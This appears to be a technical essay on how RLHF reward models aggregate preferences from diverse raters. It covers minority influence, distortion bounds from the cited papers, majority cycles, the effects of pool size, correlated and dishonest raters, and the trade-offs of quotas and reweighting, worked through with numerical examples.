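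A minority can also lose influence even when its preferred response ranks first. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on aligning models to people with differing preferences, points out that two rewards with the same ranking can produce different policies when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The policy then also depends on how far apart the rewards are. In the table's first row, $b$ leads by 0.64 in average utility but by only 0.23 in pooled reward. If the reference policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5, a policy trained on average utility produces $b$ 78% of the time, while one trained on the pooled reward produces it 61% of the time.

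### A middling response that beats two favorites

With more than two responses, the pooled reward can fail to reflect several strong preferences at once. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary. The first type values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0.

Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, yet the pooled reward ranks medium first. When readers compare a medium summary with a long one, a third prefer the long one by a utility gap of 3, and the rest prefer the medium one by a gap of 1. Each reader who prefers the long summary affects the result only about twice as much as each reader who prefers the medium one, although the gap is three times as large. The medium summary wins 50.3% of these comparisons,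 and by symmetry it wins the same share against the short one.

This tiny margin depends on how consistently people choose. Doubling every gap raises the medium summary's win rate to 59%, while halving every gap lowers it to 48% and puts it last. Neither change affects the order of average utilities. Shirali and colleagues report a similar reversal in their example with two types of user, where noisier choices put the response with the higher average utility back in first place.

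The effect has been called "mediocrity promotion", but whether it is harmful depends on the developer's aim. Medium summaries give every reader a utility of 1, whereas short ones give two-thirds of readers a utility of 0. A developer who wants to help the worst-served group would therefore choose medium summaries, which the pooled reward also ranks highest.

Real opinions can produce the same pattern. In the Pew question on electric vehicles, the Borda winner was no political group's first choice. The average reward favored the fourth answer, "not at all likely", which was the first choice of Republicans, who made up 45% of the sample, and the second choice of the 7% who leaned toward neither party. Respondents did not report how much they cared. Shirali and colleagues inferred the rewards from how often each group gave each answer, so "strength" here means agreement within a group.

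To see how common such problems might be, they examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Sampling the answers unevenly could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. Average utility doesn't depend on sampling, so for each of those 306 questions, at least one way of collecting the comparisons must produce a ranking that differs from the ranking by average utility.

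Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B on the HH-RLHF prompts. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or mid-length text. A pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. In theory, a model can recover the average reward from labels that record only the choices on which all three types agree. Training on such labels raised the figure to 93.9%. Pooling therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in this test, with the remaining errors due to the limits of training.

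### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived worst-case limits on the loss using distortion, a measure from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that some population gets only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

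Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x) - u(y))\big)$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how closely choices follow utility. (They write it as $\beta$, which already stands for the penalty coefficient here.) If people pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

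The bounds come from the same saturation as in the two-response example. A small gap $d$ raises the chance of picking the better response above one half by about $\kappa d/4$. The largest possible gap, 1, raises it by $\sigma(\kappa) - ½$. Per unit of utility, the weakest preferences therefore count for more than the strongest by a factor of

$$D = \frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

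This is about 2.34 when $\kappa$ is 4.6, and close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large.

If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$, even with unlimited raters. The proof balances a minority with strong preferences against a nearly indifferent majority. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4.6 and about 19% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The first response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but every comparison splits 50–50, so a developer can only guess which response has the highest average utility.

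The pooled reward does somewhat worse than this minimum. If the policy may move as far from the reference policy as it likes, it produces the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most $D^2$. They also prove that it is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large. At an error rate of 1%, $D^2$ is about 5.5, so the top-scoring response always delivers at least 18% of the best average utility. (Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that optimizes win rates directly, achieves $D$.)

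The worst-case distortion is far higher when the policy must stay near the reference policy, and it can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The proof uses three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Most people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\kappa$ and $b$ at 0, while a tiny minority values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which almost always wins, so the rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend on their rare wins against $c$.

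Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and one person in 3,000 belongs to the minority. Then $b$ beats $c$ in 0.038% of comparisons, mostly because the minority chooses it, and $a$ beats $c$ in 0.029%. The pooled reward ranks $b$ above $a$, although $a$'s average utility is about 300 times that of $b$.

This matters because the reference policy almost never produces $c$, and the constraint keeps the trained policy from producing it much more often. The policy therefore shifts to $b$. In this example the pooled reward favors a minority of one in 3,000 at the expense of nearly everyone else, the opposite of what happens with the Pell Grant.

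The example also needs very consistent people, who pick the worst response over the best only once in 22,000 comparisons. If they made that error 1% of the time, the loss would be a factor of about six with the same utilities. However, Gölz and colleagues found no limit on the loss for some ways of choosing pairs in which the two responses are not drawn independently.

### Drawing the comparisons from the reference policy

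In the three-response example, most of the comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever produce. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the candidates come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026).

They kept the diverse population, the individual Bradley-Terry choices and the goal of average utility, but analyzed a version of RLHF that clips extreme fitted rewards before training the policy. The policy depends exponentially on reward, so clipping limits how much an extreme score can raise a response's probability. They also measured the mismatch between the source of the candidates and the reference policy by $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two assign to a response.

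For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa B$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it is at most a constant times $\kappa$, which is the best possible order of growth. The exponential loss therefore comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, add that the result for matching distributions assumes unlimited comparisons and independent draws of both responses, and that it doesn't establish the exact factor $D$.

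| Setting | Distortion of the pooled reward | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint to the reference policy | At most $D^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | Gölz and colleagues |
| Constraint, with any source of candidates | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ | Gölz and colleagues |
| Constraint, with dependent draws within a pair | Can exceed any limit | Gölz and colleagues |
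| Clipped rewards, with mismatch $B$ | Of order $\kappa B$, in a representative range of penalties | Oko and colleagues |
| Clipped rewards, with no mismatch | At most of order $\kappa$ | Oko and colleagues |

The three-response example shows why matching helps. If the candidates came from the reference policy, nearly every comparison would be between $a$ and $b$. Raters would choose $a$ about 73% of the time, and the pooled reward would rank it higher.

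A developer can come close to this condition by sampling both responses independently from the fine-tuned model and using that same model as the reference policy. Reusing comparisons collected for an older model, or taking responses from several models, creates a mismatch between the responses and the reference policy. Deliberately pairing closely matched responses violates the assumption that the two are drawn independently.

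*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in a lay summary that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". This claim is about the population's average utility, which can be high even when a minority gets nothing. Suppose 80% of people value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, and the other 20% have the reverse preference. A policy that always produces $a$ has the highest possible average utility, 0.8, so it is optimal by the standard of distortion, even though the minority's utility is zero.

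Brodkey and colleagues found a milder version of this in real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and trained two methods that serve everyone the same random mixture of coffees. Compared with a uniform mixture, both methods raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

For each group, the researchers divided the utility of the group's best mixture by the utility it received, so higher ratios are worse. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.28 and 1.25 under the two trained methods and 1.12 under the uniform mixture, which ignores the comparisons. Neither trained method fits a pooled Bradley-Terry reward (one was Nash learning, which has the best possible distortion), and the researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average. The test therefore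 shows that a method that does well on average across the population can leave subgroups worse off, but it doesn't show how often RLHF does this.

### The case for discounting intensity

Average utility gives small groups with extreme preferences a great deal of power. A group of 1% can outweigh everyone else combined if its utility gap between two responses is more than 99 times theirs. Under the pooled fit with two responses, the same group can prevail only if members of the majority pick their own preferred response less than 50.5% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Pell Grant to show the harm in discounting intensity, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If one user in a hundred desperately wants a chatbot to insult a rival religion and the others would mildly prefer that it didn't, average utility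 might favor the insult, but the pooled reward would not.

Intensity is also hard to measure. In an individual Bradley-Terry model, a large gap between the scores of two responses means only that the person chooses between them consistently, so a careful rater with mild preferences seems to care more than a distracted rater whose needs are urgent. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all raters have the same $\kappa$ and utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1. A developer could instead ask raters how much they care and average their answers, but then the raters who exaggerated most would have the most influence.

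However, discounting intensity treats strong preferences that come from need the same as those that come from zeal. The student who can't afford college without a grant and the user who wants the insult both consistently choose against the majority, and the pooled fit limits the influence of both. Telling them apart requires information that the comparisons don't contain, such as the student's family income, and a judgement about whose strong preferences deserve extra weight. Shirali and colleagues use average reward as their technical objective, but they regard how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

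## Deciding how many raters to recruit, and what a larger pool changes

How hiring more raters affects the pooled reward, and the minority preferences in it, depends on where the new raters come from. If they come from the same population as the existing raters, the scores settle toward the same values with less random error, so a minority that tends to lose contested pairs loses them more reliably. If they come from groups that the pool lacked, each group's share of the pool changes, and the minority gains or loses influence depending on whether the new raters agree with it.

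### More raters from the same population

Let $s_u$ be the group share of group $u$, and let $p_u(a,b)$ be the fraction of that group's choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that minimizing the pooled loss means fitting the reward to the mixture

$$\bar p(a,b) = \sum_u s_u\, p_u(a,b)$$

Like the pooled loss, this target depends on group shares, not on pool size. A pool of 50 raters and a pool of 50,000 with the same group shares have the same target, and differ only in how closely their recorded choices match it.

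Suppose 60% of the population prefers $a$ in a contested pair, 40% prefers $b$, and each rater casts one vote without error. By chance, $b$ gets the most votes in 32% of pools of 5 raters, 15% of pools of 25 and 2% of pools of 101. A larger pool also makes the fitted lead of $a$ over $b$ more precise. The true lead is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, and the standard error is about 0.41 with 25 votes and 0.04 with 2,500. Closer splits need more votes, and at 55–45 it takes a little over 400 to reduce the chance of the wrong winner to 2%.

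This minority therefore wins less often with a large pool than with a small one. If each of many unrelated pairs had one vote, the minority would win on 40% of them. With 101 votes on each pair, it would win on 2%.

These figures are for votes per pair, which can stay low even when the rater pool is very large. However, a reward model that generalizes across similar prompts in effect combines the votes on those prompts.

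The same thing happens with more than two responses. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, study elections under the Mallows model, which treats each voter's ranking as a noisy copy of one shared ranking. A ranking's probability falls exponentially with the number of swaps between neighboring options needed to reach it from the shared ranking. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top option in the shared ranking beats every rival in a majority vote approaches 1. Voters in this model differ only because of noise, but the law of large numbers gives the same result for a divided population. If more than half the population prefers one response to each of its rivals, more than half of a large enough pool will almost certainly do so too.

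### Majority cycles and the number of responses

A larger pool might seem to make majority cycles more likely, since it contains more points of view. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, cycles are the only obstacle: some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They then show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With $n$ responses and any number of raters from three upward,

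$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. (Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the number that grows in the theorem is the number of responses.)

The proof assumes that each rater strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are independent random draws. In one version, every ranking is equally likely, and the constants don't depend on the number of raters. The other version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A rater chooses a first response at random with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed limits, and the constants may depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

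The number of raters has a much smaller effect. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the probabilities that some option beats every other by majority vote when all rankings are equally likely.

| Options | 3 voters | 15 voters | Limit of many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 76.1% | 65.4% | 63.1% |

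With three options, there is no majority winner only when the preferences form a cycle, and the chance of a cycle rises only from 5.6% with three voters to 8.8% with unlimited voters. Going from three options to seven has a much larger effect than adding voters. With ten options and unlimited voters, a majority winner exists only 51% of the time.

Even this modest effect depends on the assumption that people have no shared leanings. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, each rater is more likely than not to prefer the response with the higher weight in any pair. If the responses stay fixed while the pool grows, the majority on each pair comes to match the order of the weights, and cycles disappear. With weights of 1.5 and 1, for example, each rater prefers the higher-weight response with probability 60%, so the chance that a majority prefers the other response falls from 32% with 5 raters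 to 2% with 101. Adding raters removes cycles caused by a small sample, but not those that exist in the population, such as the cycle that arises when three equal groups rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB.

Liu and colleagues see some hope for minorities when no response beats every other by majority vote, because Nash learning from human feedback then has to spread its probability over several responses. This doesn't help a minority when there are only two responses to compare, since one of them has a majority unless they tie.

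### The mismatch that remains with unlimited comparisons

For a pool with two groups, the mixture formula immediately shows how far the pooled target lies from what the minority wants. If the minority's group share is $s$, then

$$\big|\bar p - p_{\text{min}}\big| = (1-s)\,\big|p_{\text{maj}} - p_{\text{min}}\big|$$

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the pool and picks $a$ in 10% of its choices, while the majority picks $a$ in 90%. The pooled win rate of $a$ is 74%, which is 64 percentage points from the minority's rate and 16 points from the majority's.

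Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to any number of groups and turn it into a lower bound on the distance between rewards. They measure the difference between two groups' choices by total variation distance, which for a single pair is just the difference between their probabilities of choosing $a$. Write $d(u,j)$ for the distance between groups $u$ and $j$, and $d(u,\text{pool})$ for the distance between group $u$ and the mixture. The triangle inequality gives

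$$d(u,\text{pool}) \ge d(u,j) - d(\text{pool},j)$$

The mixture is a weighted average of the groups, so its distance from $j$ is at most the weighted average of their distances, $\sum_k s_k\, d(k,j)$. Group $u$ contributes $s_u\, d(u,j)$ to that sum. Replacing every other group's distance with the largest of them leaves

$$d(u,\text{pool}) \ge (1-s_u)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = d(u,j) - \max_{k \neq u} d(k,j)$$

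The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is, meaning how much further it lies from $j$ than any other group does. The last step assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that no response's feature vector is longer than $D$. A change in the weights then changes any choice probability by at most $4D$ times the size of that change. If $\phi^*$ holds the weights of the pooled reward and $\phi_u$ those of the reward that fits group $u$ alone, it follows that

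$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-s_u)}{4D}$$

The bound depends on the group's share and its distinctiveness, but not on the number of raters or comparisons, because the derivation assumes unlimited data. A second theorem similarly bounds how much of its own reward the group loses under the trained policy. That loss grows as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks.

The bound applies only to a group for which some choice of $j$ makes $\varepsilon$ positive. Two minorities with nearly the same preferences can reduce each other's $\varepsilon$ to zero or below, even though the pooled reward may serve both badly. The proof also assumes that the fitted reward reproduces the mixture exactly, which is possible for one isolated pair but not in general. The argument about shares still holds because the mixture remains the target of the fit, but the exact size of the bound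 is not very reliable.

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the ratio of majority to minority users in a single reward model's training data and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices. They simulated the raters by having GPT-4 judge responses according to written preferences for each group.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average of the two | Average weighted by group share |
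|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss in prediction accuracy happens as the ratio of majority to minority raters goes from 1:1 to 2:1. When the minority makes up a third of the pool, the reward model already predicts its preferences slightly worse than chance, and shrinking it to a tenth or less lowers accuracy by only another seven points. This fits the two-response arithmetic, in which the response with more votes gets the higher reward and a larger majority only widens the gap.

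The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows the overall accuracy a developer would have seen on a test set with the same group shares as the training data. At 10:1 it would have been about 0.69, the same as at 1:1, because the group with poor predictions makes up so little of the test set.

The trained policies followed the same pattern. GPT-4 compared each policy with Tulu2-7B, the model it was trained from, on three pairs of opposed preferences. When the two groups were the same size, the policy won 52% to 54% of comparisons by the standards of the group that later became the minority. When the majority was ten times larger, the policy won 45% or 46% on all three pairs, so by the minority's standards preference training had made the model worse. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, and the win rate didn't fall steadily on every dataset.

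A smaller experiment with GPT-2 shows that a minority's preference can go unmet even when the majority doesn't oppose it. In the experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted movie reviews with positive sentiment and cared little about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and cared little about sentiment. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. If each group chooses at random on the quality it doesn't care about, the shorter of two equally positive reviews wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a reward lead of 0.41. The more positive of two equally long reviews wins 90%, for a lead of 2.20. The minority wins the comparisons about length, but the reward for brevity is so much smaller than the reward for sentiment that a policy can score well while ignoring length.

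These experiments vary the groups' shares. None of the studies described here tests pool size directly by holding the shares fixed and varying the number of human raters.

The nearest evidence from real people is *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which compared two kinds of rater at the same pool size. It used the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

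Some or all of this difference could be due to chance. Suppose all four raters came from one population that splits 80–20 on every pair, with no ties. On the pairs where both raters in each group of two agree, the two groups would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Comparing two random groups of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Without that comparison, the figure mainly shows how little two votes reveal about a population.

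Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers ranked six language models in the same order, because most of their differences on individual pairs cancel out in a model's overall win rate. With the same amount of variation, a leaderboard of ten models would have at least one model change rank 86% of the time. So a stable leaderboard is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

### Raters from new groups

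James Madison made the best-known argument that size itself can protect minorities. In Federalist No. 10, a 1787 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, he worried about factions, groups whose shared passion or interest sets them against other citizens' rights or the common good. Voters can defeat a minority faction, so the danger is a majority faction. Madison argued that a larger republic includes a greater variety of parties and interests, which makes a majority less likely to share a motive to oppress others. If such a motive does exist, the people who feel it will have more trouble recognizing their strength and acting together.

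Adding raters from new groups is like enlarging the republic. Suppose a pool splits 60–40 in favor of $a$, and the developer adds newcomers whose disputes are unrelated to this one, so they split evenly between $a$ and $b$. The table shows the result with $\beta$ at 0.1. The last column assumes that the reference policy produces only these two responses, each half the time.

| Pool | Share that prefers $a$ | Lead of $a$ | Policy's odds for $a$, relative to the reference | How often the policy produces $b$ |
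|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| Doubled | 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 | 12% |
| Ten times as large | 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |

The newcomers dilute the majority, as Madison expected, and under a penalized policy this makes a real difference to the minority. But if the newcomers are evenly split, $b$ stays behind however many are added. With $m$ newcomers for each original rater, $b$ takes the lead only when more than $½ + 1/(10m)$ of the newcomers prefer it. This threshold is 60% when the pool doubles and 52.5% when it grows fivefold.

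New raters can just as easily enlarge the majority, because people from a new group won't necessarily side with an existing minority. If the pool doubles and 70% of the new raters prefer $a$, the split becomes 65–35 and the odds in favor of $a$ rise from 58 to 1 to nearly 500 to 1.

When there are three or more responses, newcomers who split evenly between the top two can still change which one ranks first. In the earlier pool, where 60% rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the minority's favorite, B, comes first. If the pool doubles, and half the newcomers rank the responses A, C, B and half B, A, C, the newcomers are evenly divided between A and B, but those who prefer A put C between them. A's average win total rises from 1.2 to 1.35 and B's falls from 1.4 to 1.2, so the minority's favorite drops to second.

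Several of Madison's premises don't apply to a reward model fit to pooled ratings. In his account, people with a common interest must find one another, agree on a measure and vote for it together to act as a majority, and distance and variety make this harder. Raters don't need to coordinate, because the pooled loss adds up their individual choices. If sixty groups each make up 1% of the pool and each dislikes a response for a different reason, their choices count exactly as much as those of one united group of 60%.

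Each comparison has only two possible answers, so however many groups the raters belong to, they split into two sides, and one side is larger unless they tie. A large republic, by contrast, may contain so many factions that none has a majority. Madison's republic also has elected representatives, whom he expected to be wiser than the factions that chose them and who can bargain across issues. Raters in a pooled fit can't trade a concession on one prompt for support on another.

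One of his protections partly carries over. When factions in a legislature block each other, no new law passes and the old rules stay in force. Similarly, when raters' choices cancel out, the lead is close to zero and the policy stays close to the reference policy. How much this helps the minority depends on the reference policy. If it produces the minority's response only 5% of the time, a perfectly divided pool will keep that rate at 5%.

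### Presence and coverage

A group's choices can count only if the pool includes some of its members, and a larger pool helps most by making this more likely. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random pool of 40 raters will include none of its members 45% of the time. With 300 raters, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.2%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the developer needs 149 raters for a 2% group and 299 for a 1% group.

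In a larger random pool, each group's share also tends to be closer to its share of the population. If all raters do the same amount of work, a group that makes up 20% of the population will typically make up between 8% and 32% of a random pool of 40, and between about 19% and 21% of a pool of 4,000. A small pool can therefore halve a minority's weight by accident, or increase it by half, and the error affects every reward model trained on that pool's ratings.

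Including a small group in the pool doesn't guarantee it any influence. Six raters out of 300 still carry 2% of the weight, and when they disagree with the majority about which of two responses is better, they will be outvoted if the majority chooses at all consistently. Their comparisons are useful mainly if the developer acts on them, for example by increasing their weight or fitting a separate reward for the group. A developer who knows which group is missing can also recruit from it directly, which takes far fewer people than relying on a random sample to include it.

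The number of comparisons affects how well a dataset can cover rare topics. If one prompt in a thousand concerns disability benefits, a dataset of 5,000 prompts has about 5 such prompts and a dataset of 50,000 has about 50. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more prompts, which give the model more situations to learn from, or on more votes per prompt, which give a more precise estimate of how raters divide on each pair. The variance of that estimate is inversely proportional to the number of votes.

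Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *Judging with Confidence*, where they trained language models to predict what fraction of people would prefer each response. They used one set of 5,000 prompts with 10 labels each and another of 50,000 prompts with one label each. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.097 on the first set and 0.076 on the second. They concluded that it is more efficient to collect one label for each of many prompts.

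The comparison is confounded because the first set was used for supervised fine-tuning and the second for reinforcement learning. With a different training reward, the advantage nearly vanished for Gemma and reversed for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. The result gives some support to spreading comparisons over more prompts, but doing so doesn't require more raters, since the same 40 people could judge all 50,000. A larger pool improves coverage when rare prompts can only be judged by certain people, such as speakers of a less common language.

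### When the minority is mistaken

Sometimes the less common choice is an error, so losing it is an improvement. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, covers this case. If jurors decide independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of reaching the right verdict, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 jurors, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

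The calculations are the same as for the contested pair, with the 40% minority in place of the mistaken jurors. A larger pool removes errors when raters judge which of two answers gets a drug dosage right, but it may remove a community's view of its own custom when they judge which of two answers about a religious custom is more respectful. The tallies don't show which has been removed.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who supply evidence about an objective fact from raters who supply evidence about a community's standards. In the first case, reducing their votes to a single majority label may be defensible by Condorcet's reasoning. In the second, the developer is estimating how opinion is divided and should record the percentage on each side. The two cases also call for different quality checks, because agreement among raters is a sign of accuracy in the first but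 there is no reason to expect it in the second.

The jury theorem also implies that when each rater is wrong more often than right, a larger pool is more likely to outvote a minority of specialists who know better. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a common misconception sounds plausible, the majority vote of 101 raters is wrong 98% of the time.

### Raters who resemble one another

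Both the jury theorem and the figures for lucky minorities assume that raters choose independently. Real raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under the same instructions, which may make their judgements alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to show what this does to the value of a large pool. If $N$ raters work in equal clusters of $c$ people, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements within a cluster, the effective number of independent raters is

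$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

A pool of 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster, has the same sampling error as about 48 independent raters. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the pool's majority is right about 92% of the time. The majority of 1,000 independent raters would almost never be wrong.

Hiring more people at the same five sites hardly helps. As the clusters grow, the effective number of raters approaches a limit of 50, which is the number of clusters divided by $\rho$. Dividing the original 1,000 raters among twenty clusters of 50 instead raises the effective number to about 169. So when raters are correlated, the number of separate sources can matter more than the number of people. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters, and the value of 0.1 is only an illustration.

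Unlike correlation, which only makes the estimate less precise, a shared bias moves its average, and no pool size corrects that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned that raters who work under stress or review distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of comparisons come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a validating response by $\delta$, the pooled win rate for those responses shifts by $f\delta$ regardless of the number of raters.

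With $f$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53–47, which gives the favored response a reward lead of 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, that lead multiplies its odds by more than three. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without direct evidence that it happens in preference data, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that many raters share, including one caused by badly written instructions.

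### Dishonest raters

A larger pool reduces the influence of one dishonest rater. If each rater votes once on a pair, changing one vote moves the win rate by one percentage point in a pool of 100 and by a hundredth of a point in a pool of 10,000.

A bloc has as much power in a large pool as in a small one if its share of the raters stays the same. In the 60–40 example with three responses, just over a third of A's supporters, or a fifth of all raters, had to misreport their preferences to put A first. That is about 20 people in a pool of 100 and 2,000 in a pool of 10,000. Madison's point about coordination does apply here, since it is harder for 2,000 people to agree on a lie than for 20. But a vendor that tells its whole staff how to vote, or one person with many accounts, avoids that difficulty.

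The protection is also weaker on rare prompts. If only one rater in a large pool has judged answers about a small town's water dispute, that rater largely decides what the reward model learns about it.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a method that estimates each rater's reward and then maximizes a cautious estimate of the average. They prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make this method's policy almost arbitrarily bad, however many others are honest. The rater does this by claiming to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. The pooled fit is less exposed to this kind of exaggeration, because each comparison counts as one choice no matter how strong a preference the rater claims.

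Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with $k$ raters, any method under which no rater ever gains by lying delivers at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. For a pool of 40, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a theorem about voting: a rule that voters can't manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The guarantee gets weaker as the pool grows, because one fixed voter represents a smaller share of it.

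They avoid this limit by assuming more about which policies are available and accepting that labelers have a small incentive to lie. Their method fits a separate reward to each labeler and takes the median weight on each feature, so an extreme claim has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side of the median. One part of the error shrinks as labelers join, but another grows in proportion to the number of labelers and shrinks only with the square root of the comparisons per labeler. If the pool doubles, each labeler has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep that second part from growing.

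The median also ignores honest minorities. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it a weight of −1, the median is 1, the same as if everyone had given it a 1, while the average is 0.2.

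## Choosing the mix of raters and the comparisons they make

A developer who can collect only a fixed number of comparisons must decide who makes them, how many each person makes and which responses they compare. These choices affect how much weight a minority's preferences get in the pooled reward, and whether the developer can detect those preferences in the data at all.

### Quotas, oversampling and weights

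A quota fixes in advance how many raters to recruit from each group, usually to match the census. A developer can also oversample a small group, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population implies. Once the comparisons are in, the remaining option is to reweight them by multiplying each one's term in the pooled loss by a weight $w_k$:

$$L_w(r) = -\frac{1}{\sum_k w_k}\sum_k w_k \log \sigma\big(r(x_k,w^+_k) - r(x_k,l_k)\big)$$

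Here $w^+_k$ is the winning response and $l_k$ the losing one. Suppose a group supplied a share $s$ of the comparisons and the developer wants the group to count for a share $t$. The developer weights each of the group's comparisons by $t/s$ and every other comparison by $(1-t)/(1-s)$. With unlimited data, this gives the same reward as a pool in which the group supplied a share $t$ of the comparisons.

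With limited data, reweighting costs precision, because a few comparisons with large weights have a large effect on the fit. Survey statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size. If the comparisons are independent and equally noisy, $N$ weighted comparisons are as precise as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{t^2/s + (1-t)^2/(1-s)}$$

unweighted ones. If a minority supplied 5% of 10,000 comparisons and the developer raises its share to 20%, the effective number is about 6,800. If it supplied only 1%, the number falls to about 2,200. Recruiting enough of its members to supply 20% in the first place avoids the loss.

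Weighting also gives a few raters a lot of influence. If four raters in a pool of 400 account for the minority's 1% share of the loss, raising that share to 20% also amplifies any preferences peculiar to those four people. Weighting also cannot help a group that has no raters in the pool.

Oversampling a minority is useful even when the developer wants it to count for no more than its population share. Suppose a minority that is 20% of the population supplies half of 10,000 comparisons, and the developer weights its comparisons back down to 20%. The developer can then estimate the pooled reward only about as precisely as with 7,400 comparisons sampled in proportion to population. But 5,000 comparisons come from the minority instead of 2,000, so a separate estimate of its preferences is more precise.

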